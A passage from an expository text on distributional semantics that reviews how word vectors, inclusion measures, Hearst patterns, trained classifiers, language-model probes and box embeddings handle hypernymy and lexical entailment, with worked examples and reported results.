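A high cosine doesn't even show that two words can apply to the same thing. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) report that the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". Those of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". The distributional hypothesis predicts this, because almost any sentence about an expensive hotel would still be normal English with "inexpensive" in place of "expensive", so the two words have nearly the same contexts.

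Co-hyponyms cause the same problem on a larger scale. In *Identifying hypernyms in distributional semantic spaces*, Lenci and Benotto (2012) ranked the words that BLESS pairs with each noun by their cosine with it. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 when all the words in a given relation come first. Co-hyponyms scored 0.79 and hypernyms 0.23, compared with roughly 0.25 and 0.09 for a random order. Cosine therefore ranks hypernyms better than chance, but for a noun like "alligator" it tends to place hypernyms like "animal" below co-hyponyms like "lizard", which entailment rules out because no alligator is a lizard.

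### Adjusting vectors with a thesaurus

Mrkšić and colleagues proposed to repair finished vectors with lists of synonyms and antonyms, a method they call counter-fitting. It moves the vectors so as to reduce the sum of three penalties. With the distance between two words defined as 1 minus their cosine, the penalties are:

- for each listed pair of antonyms, the amount by which their distance falls short of 1;
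- for each listed pair of synonyms, their distance;
- for each word and its original neighbours, any increase in their distance.

The last penalty keeps the rest of the space roughly as it was after training on the corpus. The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, from WordNet and a database of paraphrases, and the procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and "inexpensive" was no longer a neighbour of "expensive".

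Mrkšić and colleagues evaluated the result on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity of meaning after being told to ignore association. The correlation between GloVe's cosines and the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, or to 0.52 with WordNet's antonyms alone. For a second set of vectors, which already drew on paraphrase data, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.74, close to an average human rater's 0.78.

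These gains are real, but people had to separate the opposites because the corpus had not. Counter-fitting corrected eight of 17 pairs that the second set of vectors had badly misjudged, including five that were not on any list. However, the corrected pairs of plain opposites ("sunset" and "sunrise", "south" and "north", "go" and "come") had all been listed. What counts as an opposite also depends on the purpose. For a restaurant-search system, the researchers entered "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, because they are competing values for the type of food.

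The adjusted space also does not represent opposition itself. The antonym penalty disappears once the cosine falls to 0, which is about the cosine between unrelated words. "Expensive" and "inexpensive" therefore end up about as similar as "expensive" and "Tuesday", although only the first pair contradict each other. The cosine is also still symmetric, so it cannot show which of two words entails the other. To capture direction, *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) added word pairs marked with the direction of entailment to 1,023,082 synonym pairs and 380,873 antonym pairs. Much of what can be read from vectors adjusted on that scale was put there by people, as with Quigley's retrained vectors.

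### The distributional inclusion hypothesis

A more ambitious approach is to find the direction of entailment in the corpus itself, without labelled pairs. The extension of "dog" lies inside the extension of "animal", and the distributional inclusion hypothesis is that the contexts of "dog" likewise lie inside the contexts of "animal". Geffet and Dagan (2005), in *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment*, split this hypothesis into two claims. One is that if a word entails another, all its characteristic contexts also occur with the other word. The other, which is needed to discover entailments from text, is that if all of a word's characteristic contexts also occur with another word, the first word probably entails the second.

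Geffet and Dagan tested both hypotheses on 200 pairs of similar nouns, taken in both directions. They counted one word as entailing another if the first could replace the second in some contexts and still imply the second's meaning. This definition is looser than hypernymy and includes synonyms. Each context consisted of another word and its grammatical relation to the noun, and a noun's characteristic contexts were the 100 with the highest weights in a news corpus. When one of these contexts was missing for the other noun, they searched the web for that noun in the same context.

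Of 113 entailing pairs, 97 showed inclusion. Most of the failures came from ambiguity. For example, "capital" entails "town", but "capital" in "capital flow" refers to money. After correction for such cases, 111 of the 113 pairs showed inclusion. The converse held less often. Of 139 pairs with inclusion, only 97 were entailments, and correcting for ambiguity barely helped. "Valley" and "town" showed inclusion even though "valley" does not entail "town", because phrases such as "eastern valley", "attack in the valley" and "industry of the valley" also work with "town".

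The web search found over 90 per cent of the contexts that were missing from the corpus. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the grammatical relation match, nearly every word turned up with every context of every other word, whether or not there was any entailment. Strict inclusion is therefore unreliable, because true inclusions fail when the corpus is too small to contain all the relevant contexts, and almost any word includes any other when there is enough text and contexts are defined loosely enough.

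### Measuring inclusion in each direction

Researchers have therefore turned inclusion into a matter of degree. The measure WeedsPrec, named after Julie Weeds, is the share of one word's total weight that falls on contexts it has in common with the other word:

WeedsPrec(*x* → *y*) = (sum of *x*'s weights on contexts shared with *y*) / (sum of all *x*'s weights)

In the earlier example, with the contexts "the", "vet", "tail" and "zoo", the PPMI vectors are lion = (0, 0, 3, 4) and animal = (0, 2, 2, 1). Both contexts of "lion" are also contexts of "animal", so WeedsPrec(lion → animal) = 7/7 = 1. In the other direction, "vet" is missing from "lion", so WeedsPrec(animal → lion) = (2 + 1)/5 = 0.6. The higher score is for the correct entailment, "a lion is an animal". But WeedsPrec is also 1 in both directions for "dog" and "cat", since they share all their contexts. As Lenci and Benotto point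 out, two sets that overlap heavily each contain most of the other, so co-hyponyms also pass an inclusion test.

Their own measure, invCL, adds the requirement that the general word have contexts that the specific one lacks, as "animal" has from sentences about creatures other than lions. It uses a stricter measure of inclusion, ClarkeDE, which credits a shared context only with the smaller of the two weights:

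ClarkeDE(*x* → *y*) = (sum of the smaller weight in each context) / (sum of all *x*'s weights)

invCL(*x* → *y*) = √( ClarkeDE(*x* → *y*) × (1 − ClarkeDE(*y* → *x*)) )

For "lion" and "animal" the smaller weights are 0, 0, 2 and 1, which add up to 3. ClarkeDE is 3/7 from "lion" to "animal" and 3/5 the other way round. Then invCL(lion → animal) = √(3/7 × 2/5) = 0.41, and invCL(animal → lion) = √(3/5 × 4/7) = 0.59. This is the wrong answer. On the raw counts, (25, 1, 8, 16) and (50, 8, 8, 4), the same formula gives the right one:

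| Measure | lion → animal | animal → lion |
|---|---|---|
| cosine, PPMI | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| WeedsPrec, PPMI | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| invCL, PPMI | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| invCL, raw counts | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The difference comes from the weighting. "Lion" and "animal" each occur near "tail" 8 times, but "lion" is rarer, so its PPMI for "tail" is 3 and that of "animal" is 2. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives this as one reason why ordinary word2vec training, which approximates PMI, does not preserve inclusion. Another is that word2vec vectors contain negative numbers, so "the share of the weight" has no meaning for them.

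A little algebra shows how much depends on the weights. Write *m* for the sum of the smaller weights, which is the same in both directions, and *a* and *b* for the total weights of *x* and *y*. Then

invCL(*x* → *y*)² − invCL(*y* → *x*)² = *m*/*a* − *m*/*b*

If the words share any context, this is positive exactly when *a* is smaller than *b*. So when we use invCL to decide which of two words is more general, the answer is always the one with the larger total, which with raw counts is roughly the word's frequency. Which contexts the words share affects the size of the score but not its direction. In the full table of counts, "dog" and "animal" each have a total of 1,000, so invCL would tie on them whatever their contexts were.

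### Frequency and informativeness

Choosing the more frequent word as the hypernym is a decent strategy, because people tend to use general words more often. In *More than just Frequency?*, Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde (2021) compared this strategy with several other methods for telling which word in a pair of nouns is the hypernym and which is the hyponym. One of these methods, SLQS, is based on a competing idea about general words.

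Enrico Santus and colleagues introduced SLQS in *Chasing Hypernyms in Vector Spaces with Entropy* (2014). It drops inclusion and assumes instead that general words occur in less informative contexts. "Bark" is informative, because it goes with few nouns, whereas "move" goes with thousands. Entropy expresses this as a number. A context word that occurs equally often with 64 different words has an entropy of 6 bits, and one that occurs equally often with 256 has 8 bits. To score a noun *x*, one takes the contexts most strongly associated with it (Bott and colleagues used 50) and finds their median entropy, *E*ₓ. Then

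SLQS(*x* → *y*) = 1 − *E*ₓ / *E*ᵧ

If the median is 6 bits for "dog" and 8 bits for "animal", SLQS(dog → animal) is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25, and SLQS(animal → dog) is 1 − 8/6 = −0.33. A positive value indicates that the second word is more general, but not that the two words are related. "Furniture" may also be more general than "dog", so researchers often multiply SLQS by the cosine of the two word vectors.

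| Percentage of directions correct | WordNet (106,397 pairs) | BLESS (1,337 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| rarer word is the hyponym | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| WeedsPrec | 72.2 | 57.5 |
| invCL | 73.0 | 63.1 |
| SLQS | 65.1 | 71.8 |

invCL gave nearly the same results as frequency, as the algebra predicts for the raw counts that Bott and colleagues used. WeedsPrec's results were almost the same. When the researchers sorted the WordNet pairs by difference in frequency, both measures were nearly perfect where the hypernym was much more frequent and mostly wrong where the hyponym was. SLQS was less accurate on WordNet as a whole, but it got some of the pairs with much more frequent hyponyms right, so it reflects something other than frequency.

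### Why animals seldom bark

The inclusion hypothesis also has a problem that better formulas don't fix. Rimell (2014), in *Distributional Lexical Entailment by Topic Coherence*, observes that "mane" is a context of "lion" but hardly of "animal", since few people write about animals with manes. People write "lion cub" far more often than "animal cub", and "lion king" is a fixed phrase. The hypothesis fails altogether at the top of the hierarchy, because people don't use the word "entity" when they write about visiting a lion at the zoo.

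Pannitto, Salicchi and Lenci (2018) give counts from a large web corpus in *Refining the Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis for Unsupervised Hypernym Identification*. "Bark" occurs 869 times with "dog" and 16 times with "animal", although "animal" is the more frequent noun. "Gallop" occurs 216 times with "horse" and 7 times with "animal". If "A dog is barking" is true, so is "An animal is barking", but people say the latter only when they don't know what is barking, and they can usually tell from the bark. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* connects this with the philosopher Paul Grice's Maxim of Quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the occasion requires.

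This is a deep objection because entailment doesn't provide what the hypothesis needs. Entailment guarantees that a speaker who truthfully says "A dog is barking" could truthfully have said "An animal is barking", but not that anyone will say it. Geffet and Dagan's 111 out of 113 is compatible with this, since their web search only tested whether a combination ever occurs, and "animal" does occur with "bark" 16 times. But a vector's weights depend on how often a combination occurs.

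Both papers try to work around the problem. Rimell removes the hypernym's contexts from the hyponym's and measures how coherent the remaining ones are. This approach tied with invCL on one measure of ranking quality and did worse on two others. Pannitto and colleagues count "gallop" as a shared context if "animal" occurs with a similar word, such as "run" or "move". They report that this improved the ranking of hypernyms only slightly but pushed co-hyponyms further down.

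### No measure wins everywhere

Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compared many of these measures on four datasets, varying the type of context and the weighting. They ranked all the pairs in each dataset and computed average precision for the top 100 pairs and for the whole list. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the proportion of hypernym pairs in the dataset, shown in the last column.

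| Dataset | Best measure (by top 100) | Top 100 | Whole list | Share of hypernym pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS | invCL | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| EVALution | invCL | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Lenci/Benotto | APSyn | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Weeds | ClarkeDE | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The measures place some good candidates at the top of the list, but those that scored best on the top 100 are at or near chance over the whole list on three of the four datasets. Other measures may do better over the whole list. On one dataset, the measure that scored best on the top 100 was APSyn, a symmetric similarity measure that cannot indicate the direction of entailment.

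The best measure also depended on which other relation hypernyms had to be distinguished from. Inclusion measures worked best for distinguishing them from parts, such as "wheel" for "car", and similarity measures worked best for adjectives. SLQS worked well for synonyms, which are about equally general. Antonyms were the hardest to distinguish from hypernyms. Choosing a measure therefore requires knowing in advance which relations the wrong answers will have, which a corpus does not provide.

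Some measures did well partly because of the dataset they were tested on. For telling hypernyms from co-hyponyms, SLQS, which measures generality, did best on the BLESS dataset, while inclusion measures did best on the Weeds dataset. Shwartz and colleagues attribute this to differences in the datasets' hypernyms. In the BLESS test set, 1,185 pairs share only 129 hypernyms, many of them very general words like "animal" and "object", so a measure of generality is enough. Weeds has a different hypernym in nearly every pair, and some are as specific as "strangeness" for "quirk".

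The results of the inclusion measure invCL also depend on the type of context. Using contexts defined by grammatical links, Lenci and Benotto found that invCL scored slightly higher for hypernyms (0.40) than for co-hyponyms (0.38). Roller, Erk and Boleda (2014), in *Inclusive yet Selective*, repeated the test and got 0.36 for hypernyms and 0.38 for co-hyponyms, which was not a significant difference. When they switched to a plain window of two words on either side, invCL scored 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.60 for co-hyponyms. They concluded that inclusion holds only on some dimensions, and trained a classifier to identify them.

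### Patterns that contain both words

An older method, which Marti Hearst described in 1992, looks for phrases that state that one word is a hypernym of another, like "animals such as dogs" and "dogs and other animals". Roller, Kiela and Nickel searched a large collection of news text and Wikipedia for about ten such patterns. They kept only pairs that at least two different patterns had matched, and only in the more frequent direction, which left 431,000 distinct pairs.

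The method's main weakness is that most true pairs never appear in such a phrase. To address this, the researchers put the counts in a matrix, with a row for each word as hyponym and a column for each word as hypernym, converted them to PPMI and compressed the result to fewer dimensions. Words that appear in similar patterns then get similar scores, so a rare breed of dog can score highly with "animal" because better-known breeds do. On BLESS, compression raised the share of pairs given the correct direction from 46 to 96 per cent.

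| Task | Best distributional measure | Compressed patterns |
|---|---|---|
| find hypernym pairs, BLESS | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| the same, EVALution | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| the same, Shwartz (52,578 pairs) | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| the same, LEDS | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| choose the direction, BLESS | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| match human ratings of "X is a Y", HyperLex | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The first four rows are average precision, the fifth is accuracy and the last is a correlation. Patterns do worse only on LEDS, where the wrong answers are randomly shuffled pairs, so a method can score well just by detecting that two words are related. Even cosine scores 0.71 there. On HyperLex, the uncompressed pattern counts did better still, at 0.62. The distributional vectors came from a partly different corpus, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but when the researchers also tried them on the patterns' corpus, they generally did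 no better.

Compressed patterns are also vectors, with one vector for each word as a hyponym and another as a hypernym. The score for "dog" and "animal" therefore uses different vectors from the score for "animal" and "dog", so vectors can record direction. Ordinary word vectors don't, because they are built from counts of which words occur near each other. A context window records only that "dog" and "animal" occurred together, whether the text was "animals such as dogs" or "dogs chase other animals", and so loses the relation between the two words.

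Marking each noun's position, so that "dog" gets a count for following "such as" and "animal" gets one for preceding it, would keep only part of the relation. Suppose one text mentions "animals such as dogs" and "tools such as hammers", and another mentions "animals such as hammers" and "tools such as dogs". Both texts give the same position counts. We can infer from these counts that "animal" and "tool" are general words and that "dog" and "hammer" are specific ones, but not that dogs are animals rather than tools. A pattern records that information only because it contains both words.

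## What classifiers trained on word pairs learn

Measures like invCL apply one fixed formula to every pair of words. A classifier is more flexible because it learns which parts of the two vectors matter from many pairs that people have labelled as entailing or not. Its input is a single list of numbers for each pair, commonly made in one of two ways. Concatenation puts the second word's vector after the first word's, so two vectors of 300 numbers become a list of 600. Subtraction takes the first vector away from the second and leaves a list of 300. Both lists change when the words swap places, so a classifier could learn the direction of entailment, which cosine doesn't capture.

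Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012), in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, concatenated the vectors of the two words in each pair. Their test set had 1,385 true noun pairs from WordNet, such as "pope" and "leader", and as many false pairs. A third of the false pairs were true pairs reversed, and the rest were random shuffles. A classifier trained on nine tenths of the pairs classified the remaining tenth with 88.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.6 per cent for a cutoff on cosine.

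They also trained a classifier without labelled noun pairs, using examples built from adjective-noun phrases. Every big cat is a cat, so "big cat" and "cat" can serve as an example of entailment without anyone labelling them, and "big cat" and "dog" as an example of non-entailment. After training on about 2,500 such pairs, the classifier was 69.3 per cent accurate on the noun pairs, about the same as a good inclusion measure.

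In their other experiment, the researchers computed vectors for whole phrases like "many dogs" by counting the words that occurred in the same sentences, and trained a classifier to judge whether one phrase entailed another with the same noun. They used 12 quantifiers in 30 combinations. In 13 of these the first phrase entails the second, as "all dogs" entails "some dogs", and in the other 17 it does not, as with "some dogs" and "all dogs". When one combination was left out of training, the classifier judged it correctly 78.1 per cent of the time on average. This fell to 71.0 per cent when every combination containing a given quantifier was left out. Always answering "no" would have scored 53 per cent. Accuracy varied widely, from 99 per cent for "all" and "some" to 2 per cent for "both" and "either".

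### Recognising the second word

In 2014, Roller and colleagues used BLESS to test a classifier whose input was the concatenated vectors of the two words in a pair. It was 98 per cent accurate when the test words had also appeared in training, in other pairs, but only 76 per cent accurate when they had not. The researchers concluded that the classifier was memorising words instead of learning the relation.

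Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, tested this on five datasets. Some contained only hypernyms, and others included looser inferences, such as from "coat" to "warmth". They built nine kinds of vector from Wikipedia by combining three types of context with three methods (PPMI, compressed PPMI and word2vec). The contexts were a window of five words on each side, a window of two words with their positions marked, and grammatically linked words. The classifiers were logistic regressions and support vector machines (SVMs), which score a new pair by its resemblance to selected training pairs.

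The first experiment used a classifier that received only the identity of the second word, with no vectors. On BLESS its F-score was 0.96, and adding the vectors did not improve it. On the other datasets, the vectors added 7 to 16 points. If nearly every training pair that ends in "animal" is an entailment, a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that ends in "animal". Levy and colleagues call this lexical memorisation.

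To rule out memorisation, they divided the vocabulary into training words and test words and discarded every pair that contained one of each, which removed about half of the data. The table gives the F-scores on the remaining test pairs. All the datasets except BLESS are named after their creators. The last column gives the score for answering "yes" to every pair, assuming the test pairs contain the same proportion of entailments as the full dataset.

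| Dataset | Best trained classifier | Second word's vector only | Cosine | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| Baroni | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.667 |
| Turney | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 | 0.704 |
| Levy | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

On four of the five datasets, a classifier that saw only the second word came within five points of the best result. Plain cosine, which needs no training beyond the choice of a cutoff, beat every trained classifier on two. No method did better than answering "yes" every time on the Kotlerman or Turney data, so cosine's win on the Kotlerman data means little.

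If the classifiers had learned only to recognise second words, they should also accept mismatched pairs. The researchers tested this by recombining the first and second words of the true pairs in each test set into false ones, such as "banana" and "animal". Across all the datasets and configurations, the classifiers accepted mismatched pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true pairs. A classifier that found 80 per cent of the true entailments would therefore accept about 75 per cent of the mismatches.

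Levy and colleagues concluded that the classifiers detect "prototypical hypernyms", words that tend to be the general member of a pair. The highest-weighted contexts support this. They include "other" just before the second word and "such" just after it, which are remnants of Hearst patterns, as well as "any", "every" and "kinds". Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, found the same reliance on Hearst patterns. Their method, which extracts such features repeatedly, matched or outperformed earlier methods on several datasets. But like the position counts discussed earlier, these features show only that a word is general.

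A similar shortcut may have helped the classifier in the quantifier experiment. In Baroni and colleagues' list of phrase pairs, the first phrase always entails the second if the second contains "some", and never does if the second contains "all" or "every". These pairs make up half of the test set. When the researchers left one combination of quantifiers out of training at a time, the classifier got 92 per cent of these pairs right, but only 64 per cent of the rest. Always answering "no" would have got 56 per cent of the rest right. When the researchers left out "some" altogether, accuracy on entailments with "some" in the second phrase fell from 86 to 44 per cent. This also removed a third of the combinations, so a lack of training data could explain part of the drop.

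### Why a linear classifier cannot compare the words

A little algebra explains the mismatched pairs. When a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, works on concatenated vectors, one set of weights, **u**, applies to the first word and another, **v**, to the second:

score(*x* → *y*) = **u** · **x** + **v** · **y** + *b*

The constant *b* is the same for every pair, and the classifier accepts a pair if its score is above 0. Each word contributes its own amount to the score, whatever the other word is. It follows that

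score(dog → animal) + score(banana → fruit) = score(dog → fruit) + score(banana → animal)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the classifier accepts both of the true pairs on the left, the sum is positive, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must also have a positive score. No amount of training data changes this.

Subtraction has the same problem. The score is **w** · (**y** − **x**) + *b*, which equals **w** · **y** − **w** · **x** + *b*. The classifier in effect gives every word a single number for how general it is, and accepts a pair if the second word's number exceeds the first's by enough. This captures direction but, like SLQS, does not measure whether the words are related. If the classifier accepts that "animal" follows from "dog", it will also accept that "animal" follows from any word as specific as "dog", including "hammer".

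Levy and colleagues derive the problem from the kernel, the formula with which an SVM measures the resemblance between a new pair (*x*, *y*) and a training pair (*x*ₛ, *y*ₛ). For a linear SVM, it is the dot product of the two lists. With concatenation this gives

K = **x** · **x**ₛ + **y** · **y**ₛ

and with subtraction it gives

K = (**y** − **x**) · (**y**ₛ − **x**ₛ) = **x** · **x**ₛ + **y** · **y**ₛ − **x** · **y**ₛ − **y** · **x**ₛ

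Every term compares a word in the new pair with a word in the training pair. There is no term **x** · **y** to compare the new pair's words with each other. "Banana" and "animal" therefore count as a good pair if "banana" resembles the first words of true training pairs and "animal" resembles the second words, even if those first and second words come from different pairs.

Levy and colleagues add that polynomial kernels, which raise such sums to a power, also lack the term. The formula does lack it, but the argument is weaker here because a polynomial classifier multiplies numbers from one word's vector by numbers from the other's. Baroni and colleagues suspected that this explained their own classifier's success. Such a classifier could in principle learn a comparison, but two vectors of 500 numbers have 250,000 such products, and the largest of the five datasets has 14,547 pairs. The failure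 of linear classifiers is mathematically certain, but the evidence that more flexible ones fail is experimental.

### Adding the missing comparison

The obvious repair is to put the comparison in by hand. Levy and colleagues designed a kernel that combines the similarity of the words within each pair with the similarity between the pairs:

K = (**x** · **y** × **x**ₛ · **y**ₛ)^(α/2) × (**x** · **x**ₛ × **y** · **y**ₛ)^((1−α)/2)

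The number α sets the balance between the two. They also tried a standard Gaussian kernel on the differences, whose expansion contains **x** · **y**. With these kernels, the rate of accepting mismatched pairs fell from 0.935 to 0.618 times the rate of accepting true pairs. This is a clear improvement, but a classifier that accepted 80 per cent of the true pairs would still accept about half of the mismatched ones.

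The effect on overall performance was mostly small. The largest gain was on the Baroni data, where the best F-score for an SVM rose from 0.769 to 0.859. This is the dataset where cosine alone did well, probably because most of its false pairs are random shuffles of unrelated words. The gain was two to four points on three other datasets, and there was none on the Turney data. Levy and colleagues suspect that the vectors of single words may not contain the information needed to tell how one word relates to another.

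Roller and colleagues had already added a kind of comparison by giving their classifier the square of the difference between the two vectors in each dimension, as well as the difference itself. Since (*y* − *x*)² = *y*² − 2*xy* + *x*², the square contains the product of the two words' values. On BLESS, with no words shared between training and test, this classifier was 84 per cent accurate at sorting pairs into hypernyms, co-hyponyms, parts and random pairs, compared with 80 per cent without the squares. The squares mainly helped it recognise the random pairs, as one would expect if they measure relatedness.

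Shwartz and Dagan (2016), in *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, used a harder test, the ROOT09 dataset, which included mismatched pairs such as "apple" and "animal" from the start. A linear classifier over concatenated vectors had an F-score of 0.91 for co-hyponyms but only 0.25 for hypernyms. Adding a hidden layer, which allows a neural network to combine values from the two vectors, raised the hypernym score to 0.45. A classifier that used only the grammatical paths linking the two words in Wikipedia sentences, without the word vectors, scored 0.66.

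Shwartz and Dagan combined the vectors with the paths, which raised the average score over all relations from 0.72 to 0.81. The combined system got 562 test pairs right that the hidden-layer classifier got wrong, and Shwartz and Dagan attributed 72 per cent of these errors to lexical memorisation. For example, the hidden-layer classifier classified a toaster as a vehicle because most training pairs ending in "vehicle" were true. The vectors did better with more flexible classifiers, but sentences that mention both words were better evidence on these pairs.

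### From BERT to Llama

All of these experiments used static vectors. Contextual vectors might do better, but the first results for BERT were discouraging. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) paired nouns with hypernyms from a set of nine, such as "bird" or "vehicle", and placed each word in its own Wikipedia sentence. Their probe received both vectors, their difference and their entry-by-entry product, which gave it the comparison between the two words that linear classifiers lack. They made the false pairs hard to reject by choosing a wrong hypernym from the same broad group as the right one.

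| Accuracy (%) | Hypernyms seen in training | Hypernyms not seen |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.8 | 58.5 |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| best static vectors, both words | 62.5 | 58.2 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe presumably learned where birds, insects and vehicles each lie in BERT's vector space. It was not just recognising prototypical hypernyms, because the hypernym alone was useless. BERT's advantage over static vectors disappeared when the hypernym was new to the probe, but the data contained only nine hypernyms, so the probe had few examples from which to learn a general relation.

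Classifiers do better on vectors from newer models. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed three language models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and allowed no word to appear in both training and test. They put each pair into a neutral prompt such as "Consider A and B together" and trained a linear probe to identify the relation from the average of the prompt's vectors. At Llama's best layer, the probe was 75 per cent accurate on hypernyms and 84 per cent on hyponyms, compared with 56 and 64 per cent for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

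The researchers then tested whether the probe could follow a change of direction by swapping the two words in the prompt and changing the correct label to match, so that a hypernym pair became a hyponym pair and vice versa. With synonyms and antonyms left out, accuracy on Llama fell from 88 to 81 per cent for the original hypernym pairs and from 89 to 65 per cent for the original hyponym pairs. The probe recovers some information about direction, but not equally well both ways.

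This is much better than chance, but it is not a result about word vectors alone, because both words were in the same prompt and the language model's layers could relate them before the probe received any input. The model may have made the comparison that a linear classifier cannot.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, a paper from July, removed this help by taking the two words from separate sentences. Their probe scores each relation *r* with its own table of weights, **W**ᵣ:

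scoreᵣ(*x*, *y*) = **x**ᵀ **W**ᵣ **y**

The probe multiplies every number in one word's vector by every number in the other's, so it compares the words directly. If the matrix **W**ᵣ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the score is the dot product. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers also trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score, to remove the part that a probe can achieve by learning how common each relation is. The static vectors came from fastText, a method related to word2vec.

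| Score above random vectors | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypernymy, F-score | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| right in both orders | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| indirect hypernymy, F-score | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Contextual vectors do only slightly better than static ones here. Before the subtraction, the probe on Llama had an F-score of 0.49 for hypernymy, and it classified both orders correctly for a quarter of the hypernym pairs. The last row shows a test of transitivity, in which the probe trained only on direct steps, such as "robin" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", and had to recognise longer ones, such as "robin" to "animal". Its performance fell as the number of steps grew, and at nine steps even Llama's vectors were no better than random ones.

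These scores may understate what the vectors contain. Cao and colleagues used vectors from each model's last layer, whereas Diera and Scherp found most of the evidence in the middle layers. Both studies also used models that are small by current standards, so neither shows what the vectors of the largest models contain.

A probe's score does not measure the model's own ability. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a model can answer correctly by computing something that is not in either word's vector. Diera and Scherp altered the features inside Llama that their probe relied on, which reliably changed the probe's output, but they did not test whether it changed Llama's answers. Cao and colleagues likewise make no claim about how well their models would do if asked directly.

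In October 2026, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka reported results for 17 language models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*. Each model read the dictionary definitions of two words, without the words themselves, and named the relation between them, once in each order. An answer counted only if it was right in both orders. The best F-score for hypernymy was 0.72, against 0.26 for random guessing and 0.49 for a small classifier trained on vectors of the definitions. The models had to reply with a single digit and could not reason first, so they may know more than these scores show. There is no human score for comparison. When a model got a hypernym pair right in only one order, it gave the same label in both orders 68 per cent of the time, which would mean that each thing was a kind of the other.

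## Representing words as regions or ordered points

The measures and classifiers described so far treat each word as a point and test entailment with a separate formula. Another approach changes the representation so that entailment becomes a geometric relation between the representations of two words.

A point has no extension by itself. We could place entities in the same space as words and count Rex as a dog if his vector is close enough to the one for "dog", but we would need a cutoff for how close is close enough. Using one cutoff for all words fails because it makes every word's extension equally large. If "dog" and "animal" each cover everything within a distance of 1 from their points, the circle for "animal" contains the circle for "dog" only if the two points coincide. Each word therefore needs its own boundary, which makes it a region. In *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*,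 Emerson recommends regions, or classifiers that accept or reject each entity, like the truth functions that Emerson's own models learn from text. With regions, "dog" entails "animal" if the region for "dog" lies inside the region for "animal".

Emerson argues that a probability distribution, though it resembles a region with soft edges, is a different kind of object. Suppose that entities lie along a line, with dogs spread evenly over a stretch of length 1 and animals spread evenly over a stretch of length 10 that includes it. Each distribution must add up to 1, so the density is 1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal". A dog named Rex would then score ten times higher as a dog than as an animal, and a cutoff of 0.5 would classify him as a dog but not as an animal. We could give "animal" a lower cutoff, but then the regions defined by the cutoffs would determine what each word applies to.

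### Order embeddings and boxes

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, kept one point per word but replaced distance with an ordering. All the numbers are zero or above, and *x* entails *y* if *x* has at least as large a number as *y* in every dimension. If "animal" is (1, 1) and "dog" is (3, 2), then "dog" entails "animal" and not the reverse. The most general possible word sits at (0, 0). Training reduces a penalty for violations:

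E(*x* → *y*) = sum over dimensions of max(0, *yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

The penalty is 0 for "a dog is an animal" and 2² + 1² = 5 for "an animal is a dog". The ordering is transitive by definition, unlike cosine similarity.

Each point also defines a region containing all the points that are at least as large in every dimension. These regions have no outer edge, so any two overlap. If "cat" is (2, 3), the point (3, 3) lies in the regions of both "cat" and "dog". *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (2018) describes the general rule that taking the larger number in each dimension gives the point where two words meet. Such a point always exists, so order embeddings cannot express that no dog is a cat.

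Boxes can, because they have an edge on every side. Here are four of them in two dimensions, with invented positions:

| Word | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 40 |
| dog | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 6 |
| cat | 4 to 6 | 1 to 4 | 6 |
| pet | 2 to 5 | 1 to 4 | 9 |

If entities are spread evenly over the space, the share of one box that lies inside another is a conditional probability:

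P(*y* | *x*) = area(*x* ∩ *y*) / area(*x*)

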